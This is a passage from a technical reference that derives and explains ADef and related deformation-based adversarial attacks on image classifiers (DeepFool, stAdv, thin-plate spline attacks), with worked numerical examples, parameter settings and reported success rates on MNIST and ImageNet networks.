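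### Computing the two gradients

Most of the computation goes into the classifier's gradient, which DeepFool also uses. To emulate a black-box attacker, the thesis estimated the derivatives numerically from the classifier's outputs. Estimating them one pixel at a time takes at least 784 extra queries for a single MNIST image, but the thesis reports that a simple dimensionality reduction lowered this number significantly.

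The spatial gradient depends only on the image. Alaifari and colleagues approximate it by finite differences, subtracting the values of nearby pixels. In one common version, the horizontal slope is half the difference between the right and left neighbours, and the vertical slope is calculated the same way from the neighbours above and below.

The approximation is crude at a sharp edge. In the row (0, 0, 1, 1), the third pixel has a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right, so its estimated slope is 0.5. With this estimate, an arrow of length 1 should lower the pixel's value by 0.5 when it points left and raise it by 0.5 when it points right. The left arrow actually lowers the value by 1, and the right arrow leaves it unchanged. The estimate is off because it averages the slopes on the two sides of the pixel, which are 1 and 0.

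Bilinear interpolation has such a kink at nearly every pixel, and ADef needs a derivative there because a zero-length arrow ends on a pixel. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) deals with the same difficulty in a network component that learns to warp its own input. It uses sub-gradients, which extend the derivative to points where a function has a kink. Its printed formula correctly gives the difference between neighbouring values at positions between pixels, but exactly on a pixel it reduces to that pixel's own value, which would mean a slope of 1 in the middle of a uniformly white area. An implementation of ADef should therefore take differences between neighbours instead of applying that formula at the zero field.

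### Solving for the field

The linearised gap reaches zero when

Σ α(s, t) · τ(s, t) = −f(x)

This is a single equation in the two coordinates of every arrow, which makes 1,568 unknowns for an MNIST digit and 178,802 for a 299-by-299-pixel photograph. Infinitely many fields satisfy it, and Alaifari and colleagues choose the least-squares solution, which has the smallest total squared displacement Σ‖τ(s, t)‖₂².

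DeepFool's argument carries over with α in place of the pixel gradient, so the solution is

τ = −f(x) α / A, where A = Σ‖α(s, t)‖₂²

Substituting this into the equation gives Σ α · τ = −f(x) A / A = −f(x), as required. The two methods then match term by term.

| | DeepFool | ADef |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | r, one number per pixel value | τ, two numbers per pixel position |
| Linearised function | f(x + r) at r = 0 | f(x∘(id + τ)) at τ = 0 |
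| Derivative | ∇f(x) | α = Σ_i (∇f(x))_i ∇x_i |
| Equation | ∇f(x) · r = −f(x) | Σ α · τ = −f(x) |
| Minimised quantity | sum of squared pixel changes | sum of squared displacements |
| Step | −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂² | −f(x) α / ‖α‖₂² |
| No step exists when | ∇f(x) = 0 | α = 0 |

Here A and ‖α‖₂² are the same quantity. Alaifari and colleagues consider only fields whose arrows end inside the image, but the formula does not guarantee this for pixels near the border.

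As an example, take a greyscale image with f = −5 in which only two pixels have a nonzero α. At the first pixel, the classifier's gradient is 6 and the image gets brighter to the right, with a spatial gradient of (0.5, 0), so α = (3, 0). At the second, the classifier's gradient is −8 and the image gets darker downward, with a spatial gradient of (0, −0.5), so α = (0, 4). A is 9 + 16 = 25, and the step is

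τ = (5/25) α = (0.6, 0) at the first pixel and (0, 0.8) at the second

The first pixel takes its new value from a point 0.6 pixels to the right, where the image is brighter, and the second from a point 0.8 pixels further down, where it is darker. The estimated rise in the gap is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is the required rise. Because the true gap does not change linearly with the deformation, ADef then deforms the image and computes a new step from the result.

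### Why the arrows are longest at edges

The length of each arrow is proportional to the length of α at that pixel, which is the classifier's gradient times the steepness of the image. If two pixels in a greyscale image have the same classifier gradient, but one lies on an edge with a slope of 0.5 and the other in the sky with a slope of 0.01, the arrow on the edge is 50 times as long. Each pixel contributes α · τ to closing the gap, and this grows with the square of α's length, so the pixel on the edge contributes 2,500 times as much.

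In a flat region the spatial gradient is zero, so α and the arrow are zero, however sensitive the classifier is to those pixels. If the whole image is flat, A is zero and ADef cannot take a step.

The displacement at each pixel depends on the classifier's gradient as well as the image's gradient, so an edge in the background may barely move if the gap between the class scores hardly depends on the pixels there. Alaifari and colleagues therefore conclude that the field concentrates on edges provided that the classifier's gradient is moderate.

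In a greyscale image, α also determines the direction of the arrows. It is parallel to the spatial gradient, so each arrow points straight across the edge, towards either the brighter or the darker side. Moving a pixel along a straight edge would only replace its value with an equal one. The sign of the classifier's gradient determines which side each arrow points to. Because this sign can change from one pixel to the next, neighbouring arrows can point in opposite directions, which makes a clean edge ragged.

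### Smoothing the field without losing the solution

ADef smooths the field τ with a Gaussian filter so that neighbouring pixels move together. The filter replaces each arrow with a weighted average of the arrows around it, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and averages the horizontal and vertical parts separately. We write S for this operation, so Sτ is the smoothed field.

If the finished step is smoothed, its arrows usually no longer close the gap. Suppose the example's two pixels are neighbours and the filter gives each pixel a weight of 0.75 on its own arrow and 0.25 on the other's. The field (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) becomes (0.45, 0.2), (0.15, 0.6). Its estimated effect is 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.75, or three quarters of the 5 required.

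Alaifari and colleagues avoid this by searching only among smoothed fields from the start. Let τ = Sσ, where σ is some unsmoothed field. The equation becomes

Σ α · (Sσ) = −f(x)

A Gaussian filter is symmetric (self-adjoint, in their terms). The weight of pixel p in the average at pixel q equals the weight of q in the average at p. The filter can therefore move from one side of the product to the other:

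Σ (Sα) · σ = −f(x)

This has the same form as before, with Sα in place of α, so the least-squares solution for σ is −f(x) Sα / ‖Sα‖₂². Smoothing σ gives the field that ADef uses:

τ = Sσ = −f(x) S²α / ‖Sα‖₂²

S²α is α smoothed twice. The first smoothing comes from moving the filter onto α, and the second from turning σ back into τ. Substituting the field into the original equation shows that the gap still closes. By symmetry, Σ α · S²α = Σ (Sα) · (Sα) = ‖Sα‖₂², which cancels the denominator and leaves −f(x).

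For the two neighbouring pixels, Sα is (2.25, 1), (0.75, 3), with a total square of 15.625. Smoothing once more gives (1.875, 1.5), (1.125, 2.5), and multiplying by 5/15.625 = 0.32 gives

τ = (0.6, 0.48) at the first pixel and (0.36, 0.8) at the second

The estimated effect is again 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The angle between the arrows has fallen from 90 to 27 degrees. The added parts, 0.48 and 0.36, make the arrows more alike but don't help close the gap, because α is zero in those directions. They also raise the maximum displacement from 0.8 to 0.88. Alaifari and colleagues measured a similar increase on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, where the average maximum displacement was 0.53 pixels without smoothing and 0.60 with a filter of standard deviation 1.

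Applying a Gaussian filter twice has nearly the same effect as applying one that is √2 times as wide, so two passes with a standard deviation of 1 pixel smooth α about as much as one pass with a standard deviation of 1.4 pixels. The symmetry can fail near the border of the image, where part of the filter lies outside. If a program compensates by increasing the weights of the remaining pixels, two pixels near the border may no longer have equal weights in each other's averages. The step then closes slightly more or less of the gap than it should.

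The smoothed step minimises the total square of σ rather than τ. A Gaussian filter weakens fine detail but hardly ever removes it completely, so practically any field is the smoothed version of some much rougher one. Minimising the size of τ over all smoothed fields would therefore give back the original unsmoothed step. Minimising σ penalises ragged fields, because a ragged τ requires an even more ragged and much larger σ.

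### Two measures of size

Least squares keeps the total squared displacement small, but ADef compares fields by their maximum displacement. When there are several candidate labels, it computes a step towards each and takes the step with the smallest maximum displacement. Alaifari and colleagues also report the final field's maximum displacement, and they count an attack as successful only if it is at most 3 pixels.

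DeepFool doesn't have this mismatch, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adapt both the label choice and the step to the norm they use. Deriving a step that does the same for maximum displacement takes a few lines. The derivation is this reference's own and is not part of ADef.

Suppose that no arrow may be longer than M. The arrow at (s, t) raises the linearised gap most when it points along α(s, t) at full length, which adds M‖α(s, t)‖₂. All the arrows together can add at most M Σ‖α(s, t)‖₂, so closing the gap requires

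M ≥ |f(x)| / Σ‖α(s, t)‖₂

The field that achieves this minimum gives every arrow the same length:

τ(s, t) = (|f(x)| / Σ‖α‖₂) · α(s, t) / ‖α(s, t)‖₂

Where α is zero, the arrow can also be zero. The formula resembles DeepFool's ℓ∞ step, except that the direction of each pixel's arrow replaces the sign of the pixel's change.

In the two-pixel example, the lengths of α are 3 and 4, so both arrows have length 5/7 = 0.714.

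| Step | First pixel | Second pixel | Total squared displacement | Maximum displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Lowest maximum | (0.714, 0) | (0, 0.714) | 1.02 | 0.714 |
| Least squares, smoothed | (0.6, 0.48) | (0.36, 0.8) | 1.36 | 0.88 |

Each of the first two steps is best by its own measure, and here they differ little. They differ more when α is much larger at a few pixels than elsewhere. Suppose the gap is −11, and α has length 10 at one pixel and length 1 at a hundred others. The least-squares step moves the one pixel by 0.55 and the others by 0.055, whereas a field whose arrows all have length 0.1 closes the same gap. The maximum displacement of the least-squares step is 5.5 times as large as necessary. α is often uneven in this way because real images have a few sharp edges and large areas with little contrast.

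A low maximum displacement also has disadvantages. Every pixel where α is not exactly zero moves by the full amount, even in a nearly flat sky, where faint noise determines the direction. The field no longer concentrates on edges, and neighbouring pixels can move by the full amount in opposite directions. The least-squares step is easier to smooth into a coherent deformation because it already moves pixels very little where moving them has little effect.

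The mismatch can also lead ADef to the wrong label. Consider two candidates, again with only two pixels that matter.

| Candidate | Score gap | Lengths of α | Least-squares arrows | Square root of total squared displacement | Lowest possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 3 and 4 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| B | −7 | 7 and 3 | 0.84 and 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.700 |

ADef steps towards A, because 0.80 is less than 0.84. Yet B is closer by total squared displacement, and also by maximum displacement if each label gets the step that minimises that measure. ADef would select B if it kept the least-squares step but chose the label with the lowest |f(x)|/‖α‖₂, which is DeepFool's rule with α as the gradient. The choice of rule could have affected the MNIST tests of Alaifari and colleagues, where every wrong label was a candidate, but not their main ImageNet tests, where ADef targeted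 only the label with the second-highest probability.

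## Running the iteration and choosing its settings

ADef repeats the step derived above on each newly deformed image until the label changes, just as DeepFool does with pixel values.

### The loop

ADef starts with the current image y equal to the original x, whose correct label is l. It then repeats four operations.

1. For each candidate label k, it computes the score gap and α at y, and from them the smoothed field that would close the gap if the gap were linear.
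2. It keeps the field with the smallest maximum displacement.
3. It deforms y with that field, and the result becomes the new y.
4. It runs the classifier on the new y. If the label is still l, it goes back to the first operation. Otherwise it returns y.

Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at positions 9 to 14, and the smoothing moves all of them by the same amount. The score gap is f = 10v − 5, where v is the brightness at pixel 10, so the gap closes when v reaches 0.5. The original row has that brightness at position 12, two pixels to the right. The slope in the table is half the difference between the two neighbours of pixel 10, and the next arrow is the remaining gap divided by 10 times the slope.

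| Iteration | Brightness at pixel 10 | Score gap | Slope | Next arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | −3.000 | 0.200 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 0.450 | −0.500 | 0.125 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.490 | −0.100 | 0.115 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.499 | −0.013 | | |

The row's brightness increases more slowly towards the right, so every arrow is slightly too short. The gap shrinks towards zero without crossing it, so the loop could run forever.

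For such cases Alaifari and colleagues add up the fields from all the iterations, τ* = τ₁ + … + τ_n, enlarge the sum by an overshoot factor 1 + η, and deform the original image once with the result:

y = x∘(id + (1 + η)τ*)

The arrows in the table add up to 1.987 pixels. Setting η = 0.2 lengthens the total to 2.384 pixels, where the original row has a brightness of 0.538. The gap is then +0.38 and the label has changed. An arrow just over 2 pixels long would have been enough to change the label, so this one is about 19% too long. Searching back towards the boundary can remove the excess.

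DeepFool's overshoot of 0.02 would also have worked in this example. ADef may use larger values because it applies the enlarged field to the original image, and the sum of the fields only approximates the effect of the successive iterations, so the overshoot has to cover that error as well. Because the overshoot produces a new image, a program should run the classifier on it before counting the attack as a success.

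Alaifari and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate labels | all nine wrong labels | the runner-up only |
| Standard deviation of the filter | 0.5 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Overshoot η | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Largest displacement counted as a success | 3 pixels | 3 pixels |
| The same limit as a share of image width | 10.7% | 1.0% (Inception-v3), 1.3% (ResNet-101) |

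### Which labels to try

In each iteration, ADef needs a gradient for every candidate label. With nine candidates on MNIST, it computes the gradients of all ten scores per iteration, or nearly a hundred gradients over an average run of almost ten iterations. On ImageNet, trying all 999 wrong labels would take a thousand gradients per iteration. If the runner-up is the only candidate, ADef needs only the gradient of one score gap per iteration, which adds up to about four gradients for an average photograph.

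The runner-up may not be the easiest label to reach, just as fox was not in the two-pixel "cat" example. ADef may therefore have found larger displacements on ImageNet than it would have with more candidates. As a compromise, the general form of the algorithm can limit the candidates to the m labels whose scores are closest to that of the correct label.

### How wide to make the filter

A wider Gaussian filter gives less weight to a pixel's own arrow. In one pass, that arrow makes up about 62% of the average at a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, 16% at 1 pixel and 0.25% at 8 pixels. ADef makes two passes, which mix neighbouring arrows more than one pass would.

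Without smoothing, the loop can get stuck. In the row above, only pixel 10 affects the score gap, so only pixel 10 moves. The first arrow again raises its brightness to 0.45, but its neighbours stay at 0 and 0.4, so it is now brighter than both. The estimated slope is still 0.2, because it depends only on the neighbours. ADef therefore moves the pixel further right, towards the neighbour at 0.4, and its brightness drops to 0.4375. In later iterations the brightness sinks towards 0.4 and the score gap settles at −1. Each iteration still adds about half a pixel to the summed field, although the image hardly changes. A summed field that keeps growing while the score gap barely changes is a sign of this problem, and a cap on the number of iterations keeps the loop from running forever.

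In a real image, thousands of pixels contribute, so one stuck pixel matters less. Alaifari and colleagues tested five filter widths on Inception-v3, leaving the other settings unchanged.

| Standard deviation (pixels) | Success | Average maximum displacement (pixels) | Average ℓ∞ change | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.527 | 0.163 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.598 | 0.204 | 4.1 |
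| 2 | 95.91% | 0.769 | 0.257 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.963 | 0.313 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.168 | 0.369 | 5.5 |

A filter width of 1 pixel lowers the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points compared with no smoothing. It also reduces the number of iterations, perhaps because neighbouring pixels that move together keep the edges intact and the slopes accurate. At a width of 8 pixels, ADef fails on almost a third of the images. The averages leave out these failures, so they understate how much further the pixels have to move with a wide filter.

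Some of those failures are due to the 3-pixel limit. A run counts as a failure if the label never changes or if it changes but the field is longer than the limit. Alaifari and colleagues show a photograph of a recreational vehicle on which the attack failed at width 8 because of the limit, and they caution that 3 pixels may be too strict for smooth fields on large images. A viewer may see nothing wrong if a whole region of a photograph slides by 4 pixels as one piece. The 67.54% success rate therefore applies to the 3-pixel limit, and smooth, inconspicuous deformations may be able to get a larger share of photographs misclassified.

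### The sum of the fields is not the total displacement

Each iteration deforms an image that earlier iterations have already deformed. After two of them, the pixel at u has the value that the original image has at

u + τ₂(u) + τ₁(u + τ₂(u))

The second field's vector at u points to a location in the once-deformed image, so the first field must be evaluated at that location. The sum τ₁(u) + τ₂(u) uses the first field's value at u instead.

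Suppose τ₁ and τ₂ both point right at u, with lengths of 0.8 and 0.6 pixels, and τ₁ grows by 0.5 pixels for every pixel to the right. At the tip of τ₂, τ₁ is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1 pixels. The true displacement is therefore 0.6 + 1.1 = 1.7 pixels, while adding the two vectors at u gives 1.4, an error of 0.3 pixels. In general, the error after two iterations is at most the length of τ₂ times the fastest rate at which τ₁ changes.

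Alaifari and colleagues use the sum because they consider it a good approximation when there are few iterations. The approximation is reasonable for ImageNet, where about four iterations moved the furthest pixel by about 0.6 pixels in total. It is less reliable for MNIST, where almost ten iterations moved it by about 1.1 pixels and the narrower filter lets neighbouring arrows differ more. The reported maximum displacement can be too high or too low, so an image close to the 3-pixel limit can be wrongly counted as within or over it.

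A program can avoid the error by updating the exact total T in each iteration:

T_n(u) = τ_n(u) + T_{n−1}(u + τ_n(u))

It interpolates the old total between pixels, just as it does the image. This requires no extra runs of the classifier, so there is little reason to use the sum instead.

### Interpolation and blur

Every iteration applies bilinear interpolation again, and the repeated averaging blurs the image. For example, moving a thin white line on black, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), half a pixel to the right gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Moving it half a pixel back gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). The total displacement is zero, but the line is half as bright and three pixels wide.

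Blur alone can change a label. Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, includes one that only blurs the image, using an increasingly wide filter. When ADef changes a label after many iterations, part of the effect may come from blurring rather than movement, especially on MNIST, where the strokes are only a few pixels wide.

To test whether the result depends on repeated averaging, one can deform the original image once with the exact total field T, so that the program interpolates only once, and run the classifier again. If the correct label returns, the result depended on that averaging. Even a single deformation blurs the image a little, so it also helps to blur the original by a similar amount without moving anything and check whether the label changes.

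Alaifari and colleagues define deformations in a way that works with any kind of interpolation, but the alternatives to bilinear interpolation have their own drawbacks. Taking the value of the nearest pixel causes no blur, but an arrow shorter than half a pixel along each axis then has no effect. On ImageNet the longest arrow in a field averages only about 0.6 pixels, so most of the field would do nothing. Cubic interpolation keeps edges sharper than bilinear interpolation, but it can give values below 0 or above 1, so the deformed image may need clipping.

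The continuous version of the method treats everything outside the frame as zero. This suits MNIST digits, whose empty background is also zero. In a photograph, an arrow that points out of the frame would bring in black that was never in the picture, so a program has to shorten any such arrow.

### Folds

A field that changes too fast from one pixel to the next folds the image. Suppose pixel 10 takes its value from 0.7 pixels to its right, at position 10.7, and pixel 11 takes its value from 0.7 pixels to its left, at 10.3. The two pixels show the picture in reverse order, so a narrow strip appears mirrored. Along a row, this happens wherever the field falls by more than one pixel between neighboring pixels.

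In two dimensions, the test uses the rates at which the field's horizontal part τ_s and vertical part τ_t change along s and t:

(1 + ∂τ_s/∂s)(1 + ∂τ_t/∂t) − (∂τ_s/∂t)(∂τ_t/∂s)

This number is the factor by which the field stretches or shrinks a small area. Where the number is negative, the image has folded over. Counting these pixels takes almost no computation and helps detect ragged fields that the maximum displacement does not reveal.

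Two adjacent pixels can change places only if at least one is displaced by more than half a pixel. The average maximum displacement exceeded half a pixel on all three networks in the main tests, so folds were possible around the largest displacements, but we can't tell from the averages how often they occurred. Overshoot makes folds more likely. For example, a field that falls by 0.9 pixels per pixel doesn't fold, but an overshoot of η = 0.2 increases the fall to 1.08, which causes a fold. Adding fields together can also create a fold that applying the deformations one after another would not.

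### What 3 pixels allows

Alaifari and colleagues apply the 3-pixel limit only after the search ends. Anyone who saves the displacement for each image can therefore compute the success rate for a stricter limit without running the attack again.

They justify the 3-pixel limit only for high-resolution images, and only if the deformation field is smooth. The limit is very generous on a 28-pixel digit, where three pixels can be as much as the width of a stroke, enough to close the open top of a 4. On Inception-v3 the limit was 1% of the image width, which would be 0.28 pixels on MNIST. The average successful MNIST deformation was nearly four times as long. Given that average and the 3-pixel maximum, at least 30% of the successful digits would have failed under the 1% limit, and the true share is probably much higher.

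### Results on normally trained networks

The main MNIST test used a network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. For ImageNet, Alaifari and colleagues used Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 with their published weights. They scaled each validation image so that its shorter side matched the network's input size, then cropped it to the central square. They attacked only images that the network classified correctly.

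| Network | Accuracy | ADef success | Average maximum displacement (pixels) | Average ℓ∞ change | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 99.41% | 99.90% | 1.09 | 0.69 | 9.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 4.2 |

ADef failed on about 10 of the 9,941 digits that the MNIST network had classified correctly. Among the 50,000 validation photographs, it failed on about 410 of the 38,800 that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and about 85 of the 38,500 that ResNet-101 had. As with the filter test, the averages cover only the successes. The displacement needed varied a lot between images. Among the printed examples for Inception-v3, one photograph needed only 0.061 pixels and another needed 2.791.

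The ImageNet networks look much easier to fool with deformations than the MNIST networks. The average maximum displacement was 3.9% of the image width for the MNIST digits, but only 0.20% for Inception-v3 and 0.25% for ResNet-101. Alaifari and colleagues reach the same conclusion, even after allowing for the difference in resolution.

Part of the reason may be that many ImageNet labels differ only slightly. In one example from Alberti's slides, a network labels a deformed image of a ptarmigan as a partridge, a similar-looking ground bird, although no pixel value changed by more than 0.027. The two networks were also wrong on almost a quarter of the photographs before any attack, so they probably only narrowly got many of the others right. Fewer mistakes are easy to cause in a ten-label digit classifier with 99.41% accuracy.

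Alaifari and colleagues ran ADef with the same settings on two MNIST networks, MNIST-A and MNIST-B. With normal training, most of the deformations again stayed well below 3 pixels, though adversarial training changed this for some versions. A high success rate on MNIST needs a closer look, because some of the deformed digits have taken on features of the new label. For example, the top of one 4 has curved slightly and looks more like the top of a 9, and if a person would also read the digit as a 9, the label 9 is correct.

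### Choosing the wrong label in advance

In a targeted attack, the user chooses which wrong label the classifier should return. ADef can do this by using that label as its only candidate, but its stopping test has to change. The normal loop stops as soon as the image loses its correct label, and by then a third label may have the highest score. A targeted run has to continue until the chosen label has the highest score, and if a third label is leading, the run has to close the gap between that label's score and the chosen label's.

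Alberti shows a photograph of a fig that ADef deformed in two ways. Changing the classifier's label to "grocery store" took a maximum displacement of 0.897 pixels, and changing it to "gazelle" took 2.599 pixels, nearly three times as much. The largest change in a pixel value was 0.301 for grocery store and 0.595 for gazelle. Both deformations are within the 3-pixel limit.

On ResNet-101, Alaifari and colleagues similarly deformed an image towards the second most likely label and then towards the least likely of all 1,000. They also targeted the 50th most likely label in a series of examples, to get more varied results. These examples show that ADef can reach low-ranked labels, but not how often it succeeds.

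### Independent tests and software

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, ran ADef on images converted to greyscale from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. They used two versions of a small four-layer network, one trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and one without. The network was about 90% accurate, well below the 98.7% of the best networks at the time.

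They measured how many bits of information the predicted label gave about the true one as they allowed longer arrows. This measure distinguishes confusion from consistent error. If an attack turned every 5 into a 2 and every other digit into its own fixed wrong label, accuracy would be zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still work out the true digits. On 1,000 random test images, the network with weight decay was more robust to deformations than the one without. Aiming for the least likely label took larger deformations than aiming for any wrong label. This agrees with the fig example and is based on many more images.

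Galloway and colleagues then looked at ten deformed digits, taken from the test set without cherry-picking. All nine wrong labels were candidates, and the limit was 4 pixels on images 32 pixels wide. ADef changed the label of all ten. The movement was concentrated on the edges of the central digit, as the formula for α predicts. But they considered one deformed 8 a legitimate 6, and other digits were ambiguous, such as a 1 on a high-contrast background that could pass for a square-edged 0. They warn that such a 100% success rate can give a "false sense of vulnerability".

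Their warning about legitimate changes is well founded, and applies even more to a limit of 4 pixels than to one of 3. ADef stops as soon as the label changes, when the two highest scores are often nearly tied, so we would expect low confidence in wrong answers even from a fragile network. The network's low confidence in most of its wrong answers is therefore less encouraging than they suggest. They acknowledge that another attack might find wrong answers with higher confidence.

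Anyone repeating these tests with a ready-made version of ADef should check its defaults. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the manual for an older version of the library, describes an ADef attack with at most 100 iterations, the ten most likely labels and a filter width of 1 pixel. The accompanying text gives the default width as 0, so it is safer to set the width explicitly. A width of 1 is twice what Alaifari and colleagues used for MNIST, and ten labels are many more than they tried on ImageNet. The attack has no setting for the overshoot or the maximum displacement. By default, Foolbox measures the size of a perturbation by the mean squared change in pixel values, so a user who wants the displacement has to get it from the deformation fields.

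Foolbox still includes DeepFool (with up to 50 steps, ten candidate labels and an overshoot of 0.02) but no longer includes ADef. To run ADef now, a user needs the older version of Foolbox, the original code or a new implementation.

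## Other searches: smoothness penalties, splines, rotations and shifts

ADef gives each pixel its own displacement and finds the displacement field by repeatedly stepping to an estimated decision boundary. Some other attacks search the same set of fields differently, while others allow only fields determined by a few control points. The most restricted attacks allow only rotations, shifts and changes of scale, which have so few parameters that trying many settings can work better than following a gradient.

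### Penalising uneven movement

The method of Xiao and colleagues, stAdv, looks for a displacement field τ that makes the classifier return a chosen label t. It minimises

L_adv(τ) + λ · L_flow(τ)

where λ is a fixed weight. The first term comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack:

L_adv(τ) = max(max_{i≠t} F_i − F_t, 0)

Here the F_i are the scores of the deformed image, so L_adv is the lead of the strongest other label over t, and it is zero once t has the highest score. The second term is the total variation of the field, which adds up the differences between neighbouring arrows:

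L_flow(τ) = Σ_p Σ_q ‖τ(p) − τ(q)‖₂

where p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p.

Total variation measures how uneven a field is, rather than the length of its vectors. In the earlier two-pixel example, the score gap was −5 and α was (3, 0) at one pixel and (0, 4) at its neighbour. Three fields close that gap to first order.

| Field | First pixel | Second pixel | Total variation | Maximum displacement |
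|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Least squares, smoothed | (0.6, 0.48) | (0.36, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Common shift | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1.00 |

The penalty is lowest for the common shift, even though its arrows are the longest. It would also be zero for sliding a whole photograph 20 pixels. Shifman and Weiss found that a common shift usually doesn't change the label, so stAdv has to use a somewhat uneven deformation.

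The weight λ determines how much. Suppose stAdv scales up the least-squares field from the table, starting at zero. Over the full length of the field, which reaches the boundary, L_adv falls by 5 and the penalty rises by 2λ. If λ is below 2.5, the minimum is exactly at the boundary, because beyond it L_adv stays at zero while the penalty keeps growing. If λ is above 2.5, the minimum is the unchanged image and the attack fails.

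Xiao and colleagues used λ = 0.05 in their main experiments. For another set of examples, they tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 to find the smallest deformation that still fooled the network. One weight can't suit every image size, because the penalty is a sum over pixels. With the same unevenness per pixel, the penalty for a 299-by-299-pixel photograph is 114 times that for an MNIST digit.

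They minimise the objective with L-BFGS, a general-purpose solver that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the objective curves. After choosing a direction, L-BFGS shortens the step until the objective falls enough. The penalty's gradient is undefined wherever two neighbouring arrows are equal, as they are throughout the all-zero field, so programs usually add a small constant under the square root.

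Against three MNIST networks, stAdv succeeded on 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of images. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of images against ResNet-32 and 98.84% against a wide ResNet-34 with about a hundred times as many weights. Its objective doesn't cap displacement, so these rates aren't directly comparable with ADef's, which count only displacements of up to 3 pixels.

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, reimplemented stAdv and got similar results on other networks. Their version fooled a ResNet-50 on 97.3% of CIFAR-10 images and made Inception-v3 return the attacker's chosen label on 98.8% of photographs from a 2017 attack competition. Both tests left out images with little colour.

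Xiao and colleagues also report the root-mean-square length of the arrows, which is 0.00021 for ImageNet-style photographs, 0.0028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.052 for MNIST. These figures are probably not in pixels, because no arrow in the photographs could then be longer than 0.063 pixels. If they are fractions of the image width, they come to about 0.06, 0.09 and 1.5 pixels, so digits would need much more movement than photographs, as they did with ADef.

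The longest arrows were again mostly at edges, and they sometimes pointed in different directions along the same edge. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike, whether the chosen label was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat. Changing the label changed the arrows' directions but hardly affected their locations.

### How a penalty differs from a step to the boundary

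ADef and stAdv use nearly the same gradient. The main difference is that stAdv evaluates the slope of the original image at the tip of each displacement vector.

ADef estimates the distance to the decision boundary, so it needed only about four iterations on a typical photograph. The gradient of stAdv's objective gives a direction but no distance, so the solver has to approach the boundary gradually. Aydin and colleagues allowed it 1,000 iterations.

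Unlike ADef, stAdv keeps improving the deformation field after the label has changed. The smoothness penalty is then the only active term, and reducing it makes the field more even until the image is back at the decision boundary. Because stAdv reduces the field's unevenness rather than its size, the final field can have a larger maximum displacement than necessary.

Another advantage of stAdv is that it always deforms the original image with the current field, so it avoids the blur that builds up over ADef's iterations and the error from adding up ADef's fields.

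ADef and stAdv also respond differently to a difficult image. ADef smooths every field with a filter of the same width, so it needs larger displacements and may exceed the 3-pixel limit. stAdv can instead make the field rougher to change the label. A successful stAdv field may therefore not look smooth, although participants in Xiao and colleagues' study found the images about as realistic as the originals.

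Total variation also allows abrupt jumps. A one-pixel jump in displacement between two neighbours adds the same penalty as ten steps of a tenth of a pixel, so an object can shift relative to its background without a gradual transition. A Gaussian filter would spread the jump over several pixels.

A hard limit on the arrows is another way to control the field. Aydin and colleagues wrote each coordinate of an arrow as the hyperbolic tangent of an unrestricted number, which keeps it between −1 and 1 pixel throughout the search. They moved only the image's colour and left its brightness in place, so this isn't a deformation in the sense used so far. The outlines stayed put, which let them drop the smoothness penalty. The limit lowered the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 88.8% on CIFAR-10 images and from 96.1% to 86.8% on the competition photographs.

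### Steering the field with control points

A spline interpolates the arrows of the field from the offsets of a small grid of control points, instead of letting each arrow vary separately as in a free field. The field is smooth by construction, and the search is only over the offsets.

The thin-plate spline takes its name from a thin sheet of metal. If someone holds the sheet at given heights at a few points, it settles into the shape that bends least. A program uses one such surface for the horizontal coordinate of each pixel's new position and another for the vertical coordinate. Each has the form

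g(u, v) = a₁ + a₂u + a₃v + Σ_i w_i U(r_i), where U(r) = r² ln r

and r_i is the distance from (u, v) to control point i. The first three terms can shift, stretch or shear the whole image, and the sum bends it. With nine control points there are twelve unknowns, nine weights w_i and three coefficients. Nine linear equations make the surface pass through the chosen positions of the control points. Another three keep the bending terms from duplicating the shift and stretch. U(r) doesn't fade with distance, so moving one control point can move pixels all over the image.

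Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, use this spline against classifiers that recognise ten kinds of vehicle in radar images. They divide the image into a three-by-three grid and put a control point at the centre of each cell, so the whole deformation depends on 18 numbers. The central cell contains the vehicle and the other eight contain background.

Their attack has a fixed budget. It takes gradient steps on the 18 numbers to raise the classifier's loss, then projects each control point back to within its permitted distance. The limit is tight for the central point, to keep the vehicle recognisable, and looser for the outer ones. Zhang and colleagues chose this split because radar classifiers rely heavily on the background, where a viewer is also less likely to notice a change.

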